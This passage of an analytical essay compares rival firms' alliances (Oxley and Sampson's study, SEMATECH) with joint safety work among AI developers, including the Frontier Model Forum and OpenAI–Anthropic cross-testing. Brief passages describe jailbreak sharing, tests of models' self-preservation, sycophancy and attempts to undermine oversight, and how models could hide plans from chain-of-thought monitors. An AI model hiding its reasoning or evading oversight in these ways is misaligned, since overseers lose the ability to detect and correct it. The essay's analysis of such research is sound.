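The differences are larger when other characteristics are held constant. Take two firms that are not industry leaders, have average technological overlap and want to improve an existing product. The published coefficients imply about a 60% chance that they form a broad alliance if they come from different industries and different countries. The chance falls to 40% if they share an industry, 38% if they share a country and 21% if they share both.

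The country result is fairly solid. The industry result is only marginally significant, and in several versions of the analysis it isn't even that. This isn't surprising with just 28 pairs from the same industry.

The clearer pattern is that competitors avoided alliances that combined R&D with marketing but not manufacturing. None of the 37 alliances of this kind had partners from the same industry, although about five would have if such pairs were spread evenly. Competitors did not avoid manufacturing together. Of the 40 alliances that included manufacturing, 8 were between competitors, a slightly larger share than in the whole sample.

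Technological overlap also affected how much partners did together. Oxley and Sampson measured overlap by comparing the kinds of patents each firm had applied for in the previous four years, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix). They thought overlap could reduce joint work, because similar firms might be more wary of each other, or increase it, because similar firms should find it easier to understand each other's work.

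Only the second effect appeared. If the two firms in the example come from different industries and countries, raising their overlap from 0 to 0.3 raises the chance of a broad alliance from 54% to 74%. Overlap mattered mostly for manufacturing. It averaged 0.18 in alliances that added only manufacturing to R&D, compared with 0.07 in those confined to R&D. So some alliances are probably narrow because the partners could not have managed anything broader, rather than because they had secrets to protect. The average overlap in the sample was only 0.08, so these figures are weak evidence about rivals with nearly identical technology.

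Firms with less to lose seemed more open to broader alliances. Neither partner was on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies in 81% of the alliances that covered research, manufacturing and marketing, compared with 53% of R&D-only alliances.

Partners were also more willing to manufacture together if they set up a joint venture, which suggests that shared ownership can partly replace a narrow scope as protection. There was no such link for marketing. Firms worried about joint marketing apparently just left it out.

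Antitrust law could explain some of this, because authorities worry when competitors sell together. Oxley and Sampson doubt it because American laws of 1984 and 1993 had made joint research and joint production easier. But those laws did not do the same for joint marketing, where the effect is strongest. Joint ventures also attract closer scrutiny, and partners from the same industry were less likely to form them, as we would expect if they were trying to avoid the authorities' attention.

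A more basic limit is that the study records what firms chose to do together, not what knowledge leaked. It suggests that competitors expect a narrow project to protect them, but it can't show whether they are right.

### SEMATECH: success or retreat?

Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. Its budget was about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the US government. The members started with a broad project in an area where they competed directly with one another, developing advanced manufacturing in a shared factory.

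SEMATECH aimed to make chips with circuit lines 0.35 microns wide, at factory scale, by 1993 (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989). When the plan was made, the most advanced mass-produced chips had lines of about 0.8 microns. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalls that the planners expected to run two production lines, one using IBM's memory technology and the other AT&T's.

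SEMATECH's members did not want to show each other how they made chips. William Spencer, who later ran the consortium, remembers an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet" (National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*). Her company was following what Larsson and colleagues call a competitive strategy. The members also refused to send their best engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991).

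In its second year, SEMATECH turned from joint work among chip makers to projects between chip makers and their American suppliers of equipment and materials. Ham and colleagues say the main reason was that members were reluctant to share process technology.

The change had other causes too. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, attributes it to an internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, threatening the suppliers' survival. Moore adds that members disagreed about what they wanted from the consortium, and that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. SEMATECH could not easily do that, because its charter did not allow it to make commercial products. The original plan might therefore have failed even if members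 had been completely open with each other.

Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, out of a 1991 budget of $233 million.

The change made cooperation easier for the chip makers, but the suppliers now feared that their secrets would reach competing suppliers. SEMATECH therefore divided the work, moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally letting them keep the intellectual property.

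After this, SEMATECH did more to spread knowledge and technology than to invent a new way of making chips. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of SEMATECH's performance standards for new equipment, which helped suppliers sell their machines and members adopt them. SEMATECH also gave members a place to talk, and according to GAO, they often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

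According to a rough estimate in *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, most silicon chip makers assumed before the mid-1980s that over half of what they knew was proprietary. Most later found that over half of it was not. A firm that never talks to its rivals cannot find out which of its secrets they already know.

SEMATECH retreated from its attempt to develop a complete manufacturing process jointly. In 1991 its factory was partly empty. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993, and all three complained that the consortium had stopped developing processes and started giving money to equipment companies.

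The smaller project seems to have been worthwhile. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, conclude that the new aims were more modest but produced significant results. Intel contributed about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. Irwin and Klenow estimate that members together cut their own R&D by around $300 million a year. They take this as a sign that the firms no longer had to duplicate each other's work.

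Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, doubt that estimate. They describe the effect as only marginally significant and point out that firms coordinating their research may spend less for other reasons. They find it more telling that members paid more after the government stopped contributing in 1996. This is better evidence of the consortium's value than the recovery of the American chip industry, which exchange rates and trade policy also helped. The members had given up on sharing what they competed over, but they valued the remaining work enough to pay for it themselves.

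Under the narrower project, the chip makers' engineers no longer had to teach each other directly, but some of their process know-how could still spread through the machines they helped suppliers improve. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says that equipment and materials became platforms for process technology after the change. If a chip maker helped a supplier improve a machine, the chip maker's competitors could buy the improved machine. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with SEMATECH's help, but SEMATECH suspended this rule in late 1991.

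After foreign firms joined SEMATECH, Tech Monitor reported that members still did not want to share process technology and that the consortium was finding it harder to identify areas far enough from competition.

### Start-ups and investors that could copy them

A large chip maker can cooperate on wafer carriers without sharing its manufacturing processes. But a start-up may have only one valuable idea, and a large firm that invests in the start-up will want to know what it is.

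Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) studied start-ups in this position. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, start-ups were more likely to accept investment from established firms when they could defend themselves against misappropriation. Patents and secrecy are two defences, and a start-up can also look for an investor with less interest in copying it.

Protection can therefore make cooperation possible. Suppose a start-up has found a cheaper way to make a sensor, and a large sensor maker offers to invest. If anyone who examines the sensor can work out the method, the start-up may have to refuse the money. If the method is visible only inside the factory, the start-up can keep the factory closed and show the investor the finished sensor, the test results and the accounts. This works because the investor mainly supplies money, which doesn't require the two firms' engineers to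 meet. It would work less well if the start-up also needed the investor's help to improve the method.

The finding concerns which start-ups accept such investors, so it doesn't show how many of them kept their know-how afterwards.

### When narrowing drives a partner away

A narrower project exposes less know-how, but it also lowers a partner's relative scope, so the partner has less to lose by leaving.

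Suppose an alliance covers research, manufacturing and marketing. A partner that leaves loses its share of the common benefit, but it can then apply what it has learned to its other businesses.

| Activity | Partner's share of common benefit | Value of the know-how if the partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 6 |
| Manufacturing | 8 | 14 |
| Marketing | 6 | 2 |

If the firms do all three activities together, the partner would lose 24 and gain 22 by leaving, so it stays. The next table shows what happens if they narrow the alliance before they start. The partner may still earn money from an activity they drop, for instance by selling the product on its own, but it no longer needs the alliance for that.

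| Alliance covers | Lost by leaving | Gained by leaving | Partner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three activities | 24 | 22 | Stays |
| Research and manufacturing | 18 | 20 | Leaves |
| Research and marketing | 16 | 8 | Stays |
| Research only | 10 | 6 | Stays |

Dropping an activity makes a partner more likely to stay if the know-how it would have learned there is worth more to it than its share of the common benefit. Dropping manufacturing therefore helps, because it removes 14 of temptation and only 8 of common benefit. Dropping marketing makes the partner less likely to stay, because it removes 6 of common benefit and only 2 of temptation. The narrowest alliance, limited to research, is therefore less safe than one that also includes marketing, because the partner is only 4 better off staying, compared with 8.

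The competitors in Oxley and Sampson's sample seem to have done the opposite, dropping marketing and keeping manufacturing. That makes sense if a rival can use what it learns without leaving. Suppose joint marketing would show a rival the firm's customers and prices, and the rival could use this to take business worth 15 from the firm while the alliance continued. Suppose the rival's departure would cost the firm 12. The firm should then drop marketing, even though its partner will leave, because it would lose 12 instead of 15.

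If the partner sells to entirely different customers, joint marketing does the firm no harm, and the firm loses 12 by dropping it. Reducing exposure therefore matters more when the partner is a direct competitor that can immediately use the know-how against the firm. If the partner's other businesses are harmless to the firm and the firm needs the partner to finish the work, keeping it dependent matters more.

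A narrow project may also finish sooner, which shortens the wait for the common benefit and gives a partner less reason to leave early.

The departure of LSI Logic, Micron and Harris from SEMATECH partly fits this reasoning. They had less to gain once the consortium stopped developing processes, so they had less reason to stay. But they complained of getting too little from it, and nothing suggests that they left because they had learned what they wanted.

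The calculation also assumes that the partner learns nothing about an activity once the alliance drops it. Oxley and Sampson warn that a firm's operating routines are hard to separate. If the research engineers have to explain how the factory works to design something it can make, the partner will learn much of the manufacturing know-how anyway. In the example, if the partner still learned 10 of the 14, it would leave an alliance that covered only research and marketing, because it would gain 18 by leaving and lose only 16.

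## What could a rival AI developer learn from joint safety work?

Rival chip makers could discuss wafer carriers without teaching each other to design chips. Safety looks like a promising subject for AI developers who also want to cooperate without passing their skills to a competitor. Joint safety work is research, testing or information sharing by two or more AI developers to make AI systems safer. A serious accident with one company's model could lead to stricter laws for all developers and make their customers nervous, so each developer benefits when its rivals' models are safe.

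A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. This is an example of capability-relevant insight, which is knowledge from safety work that also helps a developer build stronger or cheaper models. Such insight is a private benefit because each developer can use it in its own products.

### Five kinds of joint work

Developers can test each other's models. One company lets a rival's staff use a model, perhaps before its release or without some of its safeguards, and they try to make it lie or help with a crime. Outsiders may try things that the model's makers didn't think of, so both companies find faults while they can still fix them. The testers mainly receive the model's answers. They could use these to train their own model, and they may find out how good the rival's next product is before anyone else does. The company being tested also learns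 from the testers' questions what they look for and how.

Sharing incident and threat reports requires less contact because staff can write most of the information down. An incident report might describe how a model deleted a customer's files, and a threat report might describe how a criminal group got a model to write malicious software. Other developers can then check for the same fault or block the same group. These reports seldom help anyone build a model, but a very detailed one might reveal a weak safeguard, an important customer or something that an unreleased model can do.

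Developers can also write evaluations together. An evaluation is a standard test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will explain how to make a pathogen. Shared evaluations make different companies' results comparable and save each company some work. The partners exchange questions, scoring software and elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best so that the test doesn't underestimate it. The elicitation techniques are the most likely to help a rival commercially, since a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test may also do so for paying customers.

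Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings. A language model is a network of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone why it gave a particular answer, so researchers develop tools that link patterns of activity inside the network to recognisable concepts. Partners might exchange these tools, their findings, or access to the inside of a model. Good enough tools would let any developer check whether a model was concealing something. But a researcher who understands why a model fails may also see how to train a better one, and a developer who can look inside a rival's model could learn how the rival built it.

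Finally, developers can work together on training methods that make a model more honest, for example, or harder to misuse. The partners tell each other which examples to use, how to reward good answers and what to do when training goes wrong. A good method would make every partner's model safer. This work also passes on the most know-how, because making a model safe takes much the same skills as making it useful, and because engineers who work together can share important details they may never have written down.

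### When safety research makes models stronger

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives RLHF as an example of a "capability externality", a gain in performance that accompanies a gain in safety. A company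 that had learned RLHF from a rival through joint safety work would have gained a way to make its own products much more useful.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

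| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
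| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks follow general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues warn that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

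The correlations show that stronger models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models stronger. But if partners try to raise a score that depends mostly on capability, much of what they learn will probably be about capability. Ren and colleagues give scalable oversight as an example. The term refers to research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they don't fully understand, but researchers increasingly used it for work that made models better at mathematics.

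Sycophancy is a more promising subject for rivals to work on together. More capable models did worse on it, so a developer cannot fix it just by building a stronger model, and a partner that learns the fix may learn little else. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and advise researchers to measure each benchmark's correlation with capability, which partners could do before choosing a project.

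Such measurements are imprecise with so few models. A correlation of 33.2% across 26 models is compatible with a true value from about −8% to 64%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which re-ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on newer models, had the same problem. Its estimate of how one benchmark relates to misalignment was 0.41 across 18 models but only 0.23 across 25.

More recent work uses interpretability to train models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model with a tool that separates a network's internal activity into recognisable features. Developers can see which features raise an answer's score and adjust them. The new reward model outperformed conventional ones on a range of alignment tasks, which test whether a model does what people want.

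In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues fit simple detectors to features inside a model and use them to reward good work on open-ended tasks, where answers are hard to mark right or wrong. This needs fewer labelled examples because the model has already learned the features. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to characterise training data and shape what a model learns from it. Both papers are about better training signals, which are not quite the same as stronger models. But a developer that can use a model's internal features to reward honesty could presumably try to reward good code in the same way.

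Other safety methods make models slightly worse at everything else, which researchers call a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial texts to a model's training data to improve its behaviour, with only a marginal effect on general capability. Learning this method would not directly give a rival a stronger model, but the rival could still benefit if its current method reduces capability more. Suppose a company's safety training lowers its model's score on a coding test by 5 points, and its partner's method would lower it by only 1. By switching, the company would gain 4 points.

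Safety can also be a selling point. If banks and hospitals choose a supplier partly on safety, a developer with safer models would give up some of its advantage by teaching rivals its methods, even if no capability leaked. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) ranked 18 leading models, and the Claude models did particularly well. It found that safety did not rise steadily from one version of a model to the next, but depended largely on how developers had aligned and fine-tuned each version.

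*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the related concern that techniques for controlling a model precisely also help people who want to misuse it. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. Companies planning joint work could write a similar assessment of what each partner might use in its own products.

### What rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues considered the same problem for rival states, mainly the United States and China. They distinguished four risks: safety research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state that shares it, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged how serious each risk is in four areas of research.

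| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other information | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

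Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification means confirming a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The partners can limit their checks to facts that both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice its security systems.

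Rivals can use shared infrastructure, such as computers and software, for other purposes, and they may notice each other's progress more easily on a shared system. The main concern about evaluations is that they can reveal elicitation methods, which draw out more of a model's abilities. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers now build this instruction into some reasoning models. An evaluation can also give a rival a target by showing how close its model is to a dangerous capability.

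Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the latter two. They based their ratings of these areas on their own judgement. They didn't compare the benefits of cooperating in each area or rate interpretability or training methods, the two kinds of work that seem most likely to help a rival.

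They also describe a leader sharing a safety technology out of self-interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. A leading AI developer might share a safeguard for similar reasons, if it could do so without revealing secrets about its model.

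Much of this reasoning applies to companies, particularly the second risk. Hamel warned that an alliance can help one partner more than the other, and a joint safety project could do the same. The risk may be greater between companies than Bucknall and colleagues' ratings suggest, because two leading developers build similar models and can absorb each other's ideas quickly. General Motors took decades to apply what it saw at NUMMI, but a developer could try a new instruction on its own model the same day.

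The first risk changes more when the rivals are companies rather than states. A state may worry that any advance in AI could strengthen a rival's military. If two companies each gain the same capability from a joint project, neither gets ahead of the other, but both get ahead of competitors outside the alliance. They may welcome this, although faster progress could be bad for everyone else.

Companies have trade secrets to protect rather than national secrets. This makes some subjects easier to share, such as cyberattacks, which two developers in the same country can discuss without helping a foreign government. Other subjects are harder to share, because an inspection that confirms how much computing power a company used, for example, might show a competitor how it arranges its data centres.

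Deliberate sabotage seems less likely between companies that could sue each other. But Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have used international standards to advance their own interests, and an AI developer could likewise push for a safety standard that its models already meet.

### What rivals learn without an alliance

A developer deciding whether to work with a rival should count only what the rival would learn from the alliance and could not easily learn elsewhere. If some know-how is worth 10 to the rival, and the rival could get 7 of that from other sources, the alliance adds a private benefit of 3.

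AI developers can learn from many sources besides joint safety work. One is published research. Once researchers had described telling a model to think step by step, anyone could do it. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues say greatly advanced deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. People also take know-how with them when they change employers. Kai-Fu Lee, the lab's first head, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company.

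Developers can also learn from a rival's model by using it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another, usually smaller, model on them. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen model further. Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' output to build competing models.

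On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using intermediaries to get around access restrictions. They allegedly took skills including software engineering, mathematics and the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer.

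China rejected the accusations the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

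Chen and Li also complain that the agencies provided no evidence, and the agencies' account has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable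 5 to train Kimi K3, which rivals Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW. Even if the allegation is true, the benchmarks can't show how good Kimi K3 would have been without that data.

A joint test would add little to the number of answers that a determined rival can already collect. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Even a large joint test, with 50,000 exchanges, would be about 0.3% of that. But the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, so a smaller number of exchanges could be valuable if the testers saw something that ordinary customers can't, such as an unreleased model or its full written reasoning.

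Distillation also has limits that an alliance might remove. It can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A company that distils a rival's model gains some of the model's capabilities without learning how the rival produced them. Joint work on training methods could teach the company to produce them itself.

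The US agencies advise American developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly change the answers those accounts receive. If this works, a rival could gain more from an alliance, because the answers it gets from joint tests will be harder to get any other way.

### From low to high private benefit

The table orders the kinds of joint work by how much a rival would gain privately, counting only what the alliance adds. Nobody has measured these gains, so the order is a judgement based on the evidence above. The table lists tests of released and unreleased models separately because they give a rival very different access.

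| Joint work, lowest private benefit first | What the alliance adds for the rival |
|---|---|
| Incident and threat reports | Knowledge of faults and attackers, little of which helps to build a model |
| Tests of released models | A closer look at answers that the rival could mostly get as a customer |
| Evaluations | Elicitation techniques that may improve its own models |
| Tests of unreleased models | Answers and reasoning that no customer can get, and advance notice of a competitor's product |
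| Interpretability | Unpublished tools that may improve training, and possibly a view inside the partner's model |
| Training methods | Know-how that it can apply directly to its own products |

Protocols and most verification belong with incident reports near the top of the table. Evaluations would move up if the partners shared only questions and scoring software and each kept its elicitation techniques to itself.

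Interpretability is the hardest area in which to judge how much a rival could learn. Researchers have published a good deal of this work, so partners who exchange only general tools may learn little beyond what they could have read. If they open their own models to each other, they might reveal more than they would by discussing a single training method.

The order leaves out common benefits, which could be large for training methods too. Threat reports offer little private benefit but a common benefit that companies can't easily get alone. For example, the US agencies allege that the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection. A company that sends a moderate number of requests to each of five providers may look like an ordinary customer to all of them, and the providers could recognise the pattern only by comparing their records.

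## What safety work have rival AI developers shared so far?

Rival AI developers have mostly shared warnings, test results and procedures, from which a competitor learns little about building models. There is no public evidence that two leading developers have exchanged unpublished training methods.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Amazon and Meta later joined, and the forum had six members by June 2026, when its director, Chris Meserole, testified before a committee of the US Congress (Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

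In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founders promised to coordinate research on subjects that included interpretability and scalable oversight, and to build a public library of evaluations. Meserole reported that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. Interpretability is one of the areas where a rival could learn most, but companies can fund research in such an area together without letting their own engineers share what they know with each other.

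Private sharing took longer to arrange. In March 2025, twenty months after the Frontier Model Forum's launch, all its members signed an agreement to exchange information about risks from frontier models. They had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). The agreement covers three kinds of information, a scope the Forum called narrow.

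| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), or attempts to corrupt its training data |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act without human direction |

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest for a company to discuss. A developer that warns its rivals that a new model can work unsupervised for days also reveals something about its next product. The agreement is voluntary, so members can choose not to disclose such capabilities.

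In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*). They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a scientist or a criminal might ask. The Forum said its system kept the exchanges confidential and protected intellectual property.

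The Forum was describing its own success and gave no figures. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports members have exchanged or whether all six contribute. A member could follow the advice that the SEMATECH engineer remembered, to listen and not talk, without anyone outside the Forum knowing.

The arrangement now also covers a purely commercial threat. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share their methods for detecting distillation by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. All three lose if an outsider cheaply copies any of their models, but sharing the methods reveals what a company looks for in its customers' traffic, which is presumably why the companies had kept them private.

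Companies were still sharing in mid-2026, though the Forum wanted better legal protection for it. In a May issue brief, it called for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). In June, Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust law and export controls. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

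### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. They published the results in parallel that August, Anthropic's under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* (2025) called the exercise a rare moment of collaboration between rivals.

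Both companies tested models already on sale, through the paid interface for software developers. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these would have interrupted the tests and left the testers knowing much less about how the models behaved without them.

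Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and its own for sycophancy, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight. In simulated settings, OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help users who wanted to do harm. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

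OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to tempt a model into inventing facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

These results come from artificial situations, and each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. A test that Anthropic had developed on Claude might miss a fault found only in GPT-4o, or make an ordinary answer look like a fault. The rankings therefore matter less than the specific failures, which the model's developer could fix.

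Neither company shared its models' internals or explained how it had trained them. They also left unreleased products out of the tests. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, after the tests but before the results came out. Each company therefore gained little that a paying customer could not have got, apart from relaxed safeguards and a look at the other's test methods. The companies also made those methods available to everyone else by publishing them.

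The exercise overlapped with a dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off this access because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

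Anthropic was thus trying to allow safety testing of Claude but forbid using it to help develop rival models, although both involve sending Claude questions and studying the answers. The company can see the questions, but it has to guess how its rival will use the answers. For instance, OpenAI could use a test of how well Claude writes code to check Claude's safety or to set a target for the next GPT model.

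Researchers at both companies told TechCrunch that they would like to collaborate more. The companies called the exercise a pilot, but they do not seem to have published a second round.

### A joint paper on models' written reasoning

Developers can also cooperate by publicly agreeing on what to preserve. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning. If a model plans to cheat on a task, it may write down the plan, so a person or another AI system can read it and step in.

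Korbak and colleagues argue that this opportunity is imperfect, because a model may misbehave without mentioning it, and that developers could easily lose it. There are several ways this could happen:

- A developer that rewards a model only for correct answers gives it no reason to keep its reasoning readable, and the reasoning could drift away from ordinary language.
- A developer that rewards reasoning for looking harmless may teach the model to hide its plans.
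- New kinds of model might reason in internal numbers and write nothing down.

They recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

The contributors exchanged arguments and published everything, so they gave away no private know-how. They were asking for restraint. For example, a company might find that its model works 10% faster when it reasons in numbers instead of words. Only that company gains the speed, but everyone bears part of the risk if nobody can monitor such models. The company may be willing to give up the speed if it expects its rivals to do the same, but a position paper does not commit any of them to doing so.

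Companies also have commercial reasons to hide the written reasoning that the paper discusses. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it did not show customers the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, presumably because rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models. Developers can therefore agree that monitoring written reasoning is important while each monitors only its own models.

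OpenAI continued some of this work after the paper, publishing a set of tests in December 2025 for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Any developer can use the tests without joining an alliance or telling OpenAI.

### September 2026: talks about a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, and modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

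OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters the same day that the three companies had been in contact about safety for several weeks. That fits The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026), which dates the talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The accounts of these talks are about standards, and none describes the companies sharing research.

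Lehane also said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). A published standard reveals less about a company's plans than a private warning does, so Lehane could be right that work on standards needs no waiver, and Meserole could still be right to want guidance on threat reports.

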